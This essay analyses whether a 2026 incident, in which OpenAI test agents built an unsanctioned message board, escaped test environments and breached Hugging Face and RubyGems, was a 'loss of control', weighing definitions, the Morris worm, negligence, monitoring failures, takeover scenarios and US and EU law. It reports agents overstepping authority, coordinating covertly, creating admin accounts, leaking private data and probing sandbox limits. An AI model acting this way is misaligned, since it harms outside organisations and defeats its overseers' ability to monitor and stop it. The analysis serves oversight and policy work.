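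| What people lose | All control over one or more systems | Reliable ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | Not defined |
| Intent | AI need not intend it | AI need not intend it | No human directed the actions |
| Duration | No minimum, but no quick recovery | No minimum | Not stated |
| Reversibility | Extremely costly or impossible to reverse | May be easy to reverse | Not stated |
| The July incident | Falls short | Fits in part | A "warning shot" |

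Other definitions differ on human intent too. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), loss of control can be accidental or intentional, and it can begin when people deliberately release a highly independent system. It can also happen gradually, as AI systems gain economic and political influence. *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, instead defines loss of control by whether a model has exceeded its authorised limits so far that its operator can no longer prevent or contain the result.

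Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found that some definitions of loss of control include failures that already occur, while others cover only very advanced or superintelligent AI. It proposes three degrees, called deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A scale is more useful here than a single label, but it still combines several facts, only some of which held in July. Asking about each one separately is clearer.

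### Authority, knowledge and the power to stop

The agents exceeded their authority. OpenAI had meant them to work alone and offline, and had told them to break into test programs, not into another company. But the shared login let them write to the package server, so the first message board in May required no break-in. OpenAI had let the software permit much more than the people in charge had approved. Some agents noticed the difference. One considered the attack on Hugging Face and reasoned, "clearly unethical. We won't."

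Some staff had noticed the board in May and June, but the leaders who handled the server's failure in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI says it did not yet know that its agents were the intruders when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after that company disclosed the break-in, to ask as a customer whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI also did not monitor the agents' reasoning during these tests, although it did so in many training runs. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it concluded that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had by then used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors.

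Outsiders found some of the earlier activity first. According to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a campaigning page from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, independent researchers reported on 4 September that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to a little-known German programming wiki in May and June. The agents had used the wiki as another message board, to share answers and ways out of their test environments. A week later OpenAI confirmed that agents had also attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

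OpenAI seems to have had the power to stop its agents throughout. The agents' model ran on OpenAI's computers, so they could take no further steps if OpenAI stopped answering their requests. Once staff understood the July alerts, they halted the test within hours, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and blocked the test from running again. By 23 July they reported that they had shut down the whole family of internal models. Six days later, they found and shut down another version they had missed, which had been handling a little traffic.

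Stopping the agents could not undo everything they had done. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol agents had copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Being able to stop a program is also of little use to people who do not know that it is exceeding its limits.

The behaviour returned after OpenAI's first correction, which wiped the board but left the model unchanged. The second correction removed both the model and the server.

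Most of the agents in the main attack stopped for unexplained reasons and Hugging Face locked out the rest, so as far as anyone knows, OpenAI did not end the attack. OpenAI did end the later intrusion into its own systems, six days after it began. The company could therefore stop its agents, but during the main attack it did not know that it needed to.

On these facts, the incident does not meet the safety report's definition, because OpenAI had a clear way to regain control and eventually used it. It fits the EU code better, because OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents and its first attempt to correct them failed, although it could shut them down.

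### How close it came to something worse

The answer would change if agents could copy their model to computers that OpenAI did not control. Patel, quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, argues that the public evidence does not rule out that agents copied their own weights or set up hidden copies inside OpenAI. Patel doubts this happened, and nobody has published evidence of it. But Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems, so the assurance that nothing remained depends on OpenAI's own work.

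Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in her newsletter that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She meant a path in which agents first take over an AI company from inside, recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring. No one can measure how close an incident is to a takeover. Her argument, written in late August, also includes a more testable claim, that leading agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden deployment of this kind within six months.

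80,000 Hours writes that "the agents are not contained". If this refers to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it conflicts with OpenAI's report that it shut down the model running them and locked away its weights. The statement makes more sense if it refers to AI agents in general, since the page lists later incidents involving other websites.

### A program with no aims

The Morris worm shows that even a small program can get out of its author's control. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University (not the Morris who compares agents to tribes), released it on 2 November 1988, and it copied itself from one computer to the next. An American appeals court later wrote that Morris wanted to show that network security was poor and that he designed the worm to attract little attention.

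To keep copies from piling up, the worm checked whether each computer already had one. Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway after every seventh such report. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check. An infected machine that was checked 70 times gained ten more copies, each of which went on to check other machines. Computers at universities and military sites slowed down or crashed.

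Morris realised that night that something had gone wrong. A friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late to help. Restarting a computer removed the worm, but only until another machine reinfected it. Engineers at several universities analysed the program and circulated fixes over the next few days.

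The Morris worm had no goals and could not learn. But if control means that the maker can stop the program, the worm was further out of control than OpenAI's agents, because Morris had no way to shut it down. An ordinary program can therefore be out of control, so denying that the agents had minds does not show that OpenAI controlled them.

The July incident was harder to deal with than the worm in one respect, because the agents were inventing their methods as they went. Engineers who had read the worm's instructions knew everything it could do and could be sure that a repair would work. OpenAI's engineers could repair a server and still not know what the agents would try next.

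A jury convicted Morris of computer fraud even though he had not wanted to cause damage. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter the computers without authority, but not that he meant to harm them. OpenAI's case differs because no person chose Hugging Face as a target, so it would be hard to show that any person meant to enter its computers without authority.

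### Negligence and rogue machines

Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety engineering at OpenAI and is now at the AI Now Institute, thinks talk of rogue agents obscures a simpler explanation. In an interview posted by the institute, she argues that OpenAI neglected basic engineering that "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She adds that the company benefits from suggesting that its models have intentions, because an attack the models chose to make would leave the company looking less responsible and its product looking unstoppable.

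Much of the record supports the charge of neglect. OpenAI gave thousands of agents one shared login, let a test continue after its own staff had found the message board, and restarted testing before it understood what the agents had been doing. The word "perfectly" is harder to defend, because the agents used flaws in the server that the server's developer did not know about. Even with those flaws, a test environment with no route to the internet would probably have contained them. After the incident, OpenAI at first blocked all outside network access for this kind of work, which suggests that it could have done so earlier.

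Haldar reaches a similar conclusion from how agents are built. A model alone is "a brain in a vat" and can change nothing until the surrounding software carries out its requests. Haldar accepts that researchers may have good reason to make this software permissive when measuring what a model can do, but they should then examine the software before blaming the model's aims. OpenAI's finding that its normal product software could cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold is strong evidence for examining the software first.

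It does not rule out a problem with the model, however. OpenAI found that attempts to probe hidden files, network settings and the limits of tools became more common during one of the model's training runs, and that the training then rewarded them. Haldar's title calls the incident a systems problem "more than" an alignment one, which allows that it was both.

The main reply is *A big week for AI denialism*, which the journalist Casey Newton wrote for Platformer in the week after OpenAI's first announcement. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. He agrees that attributing intentions to models can let their makers escape blame, but argues that companies can be responsible for what their models do even though the models are "not fully under the control of their makers". He is more dismissive of the theory that the attack was a marketing stunt, because OpenAI's models had broken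 into a partner's systems and OpenAI had failed to notice for days.

Newton is right that the two claims are compatible, and the law often treats them that way. For example, the owner of a dog that bites a stranger may be liable because the dog was loose, so the lack of control is the reason for the blame rather than a defence against it.

Nancy Leveson developed STAMP, a safety engineering method that treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, such as a pilot or an operations team, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The process becomes dangerous if the controller fails to give a necessary command, gives a harmful one, gives one at the wrong time, or stops one too soon. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies this approach to AI.

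OpenAI's staff made several of these errors. On 27 June they had the feedback but did not give the command to stop. On 7 July they gave the command to restart while the danger remained. During the attack they had no useful feedback, so they gave the command to stop a week late. In this approach, a company's monitoring is part of what keeps a system under control, so neglecting the monitoring is one way of losing control. On that view, Khlaaf and Newton describe the same failure and differ mainly over how much of it to attribute to the models.

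Responsibility is harder to assign when control is divided among many people. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, worries that responsibility may formally stay with humans while the practical ability to understand and intervene is split among companies, operators and public authorities. OpenAI ran the model, the test and the package server, so an outsider can easily decide whom to hold responsible. But even within OpenAI the ability to intervene was split, because some staff knew about the board while others had to decide how to respond without knowing about it.

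### Message boards that companies provide

Agents can communicate in the same way during ordinary operation. The 45 agents on Anthropic's vulnerability forum shared findings and specialised, much as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Anthropic created the forum and chose the projects the agents could examine, but Wijk and colleagues call OpenAI's board "unsanctioned" because nobody had approved it and its users had separate tasks that OpenAI wanted them to complete alone. An observer who saw only the messages might have trouble telling an approved board from an unapproved one.

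Approving a message board makes it easier to supervise, but its contents can still be harmful. Anthropic's pricing agents formed a cartel through a channel that the researchers had given them. Being able to read the messages is not enough either. In June, OpenAI's responders could see that agents were using the package server as a message board, but they had no rule that such a discovery should stop the run. OpenAI has since introduced a rule for its most severe alerts, under which responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

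A company could apply the same five questions to a board it provides. It would need to state what the agents may do together, make sure someone is warned when they go further, and test that staff can stop the whole group. It would also need to check that a repaired problem does not return, and that the agents stop because staff stopped them, not for some unknown reason. These checks are worth making whatever the size of the group.

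### What American lawmakers have done

Platformer points out that OpenAI had no duty in the United States to publish as much as it did. Under its self-imposed safety policy, OpenAI is supposed to halt development of a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems until adequate safeguards exist. OpenAI later paused some of its training, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold.

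Two members of the House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the attack on Hugging Face as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Developers would also have to report certain events, including a loss-of-control scenario, but only those outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began in a structured test, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it. The draft dates from 13 July, before the public knew about the attack, which may explain the gap.

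Congress has otherwise mostly asked questions. 80,000 Hours reports that thirty House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions on 10 August, and that Greg Casar, who led the group, called the reply "insufficient". Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation a month later. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders also announced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

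### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Union's AI Act already requires the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following the code of practice, which its drafters describe as a voluntary tool in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Another is that a model will help carry out cyberattacks, so the July attack falls within the code's subject matter even if lawyers reject the term "loss of control".

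The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 9 October the Commission convened its panel of scientific advisers to discuss "incidents of loss of control of models". The panel's 60 members include Hjalmar Wijk, who investigated the attack at OpenAI. The Commission evidently used the phrase "loss of control" for incidents that had already occurred, which is a looser use than the safety report's.

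By mid-October the AI Office had also written to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's case concerned three organisations whose systems its model had entered during tests.

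*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing a formal investigation into each of the two companies and could begin that month or in January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing their replies. It could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales if it found that the company had broken the rules.

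The companies' best legal argument may be that the attacks happened during research, which the Act exempts. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that the duties of advanced developers apply from a model's first large training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replies that the Act is a product law built around putting products on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale, although the agents used a version with fewer safeguards.

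The dispute matters because a test can harm people who have nothing to do with it, and it makes no difference to them whether the developer was conducting research. Soares also describes a Google model that entered three companies' systems during a test by guessing passwords that it treated as part of the exercise.

Claims about lost control could also affect compensation. Gori notes that under the EU's rules on defective products, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Khlaaf fears this excuse. Gori asks whether it should be enough that a company did not want to cause harm, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent the harm.

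### Legal duties and the word "swarm"

None of these rules and proposals appears to depend on whether a group of agents is a swarm, and a single agent could trigger any of their duties. The EU code concerns a developer and its model, so 1,200 agents running one model still count as one model. Its deadlines for reporting accidents depend on the harm. According to the law firm BCLP, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Kill Switch bill likewise lists events, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

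The term "loss of control" matters more legally, because the EU code requires developers to assess the risk and the American bill would require them to report the event. A company that accepted the safety report's definition would have no loss of control to report until recovery was extremely costly or impossible, when a report would be least useful. A definition closer to the EU code's would cover a group of agents that staff could still shut down but could no longer reliably direct.

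A rule about groups might become necessary if agents from several companies began to work together on a message board that none of the companies owned. Each developer would be responsible for its own model and might be able to stop its own agents. But if the other agents carried on, no single company could stop the group.
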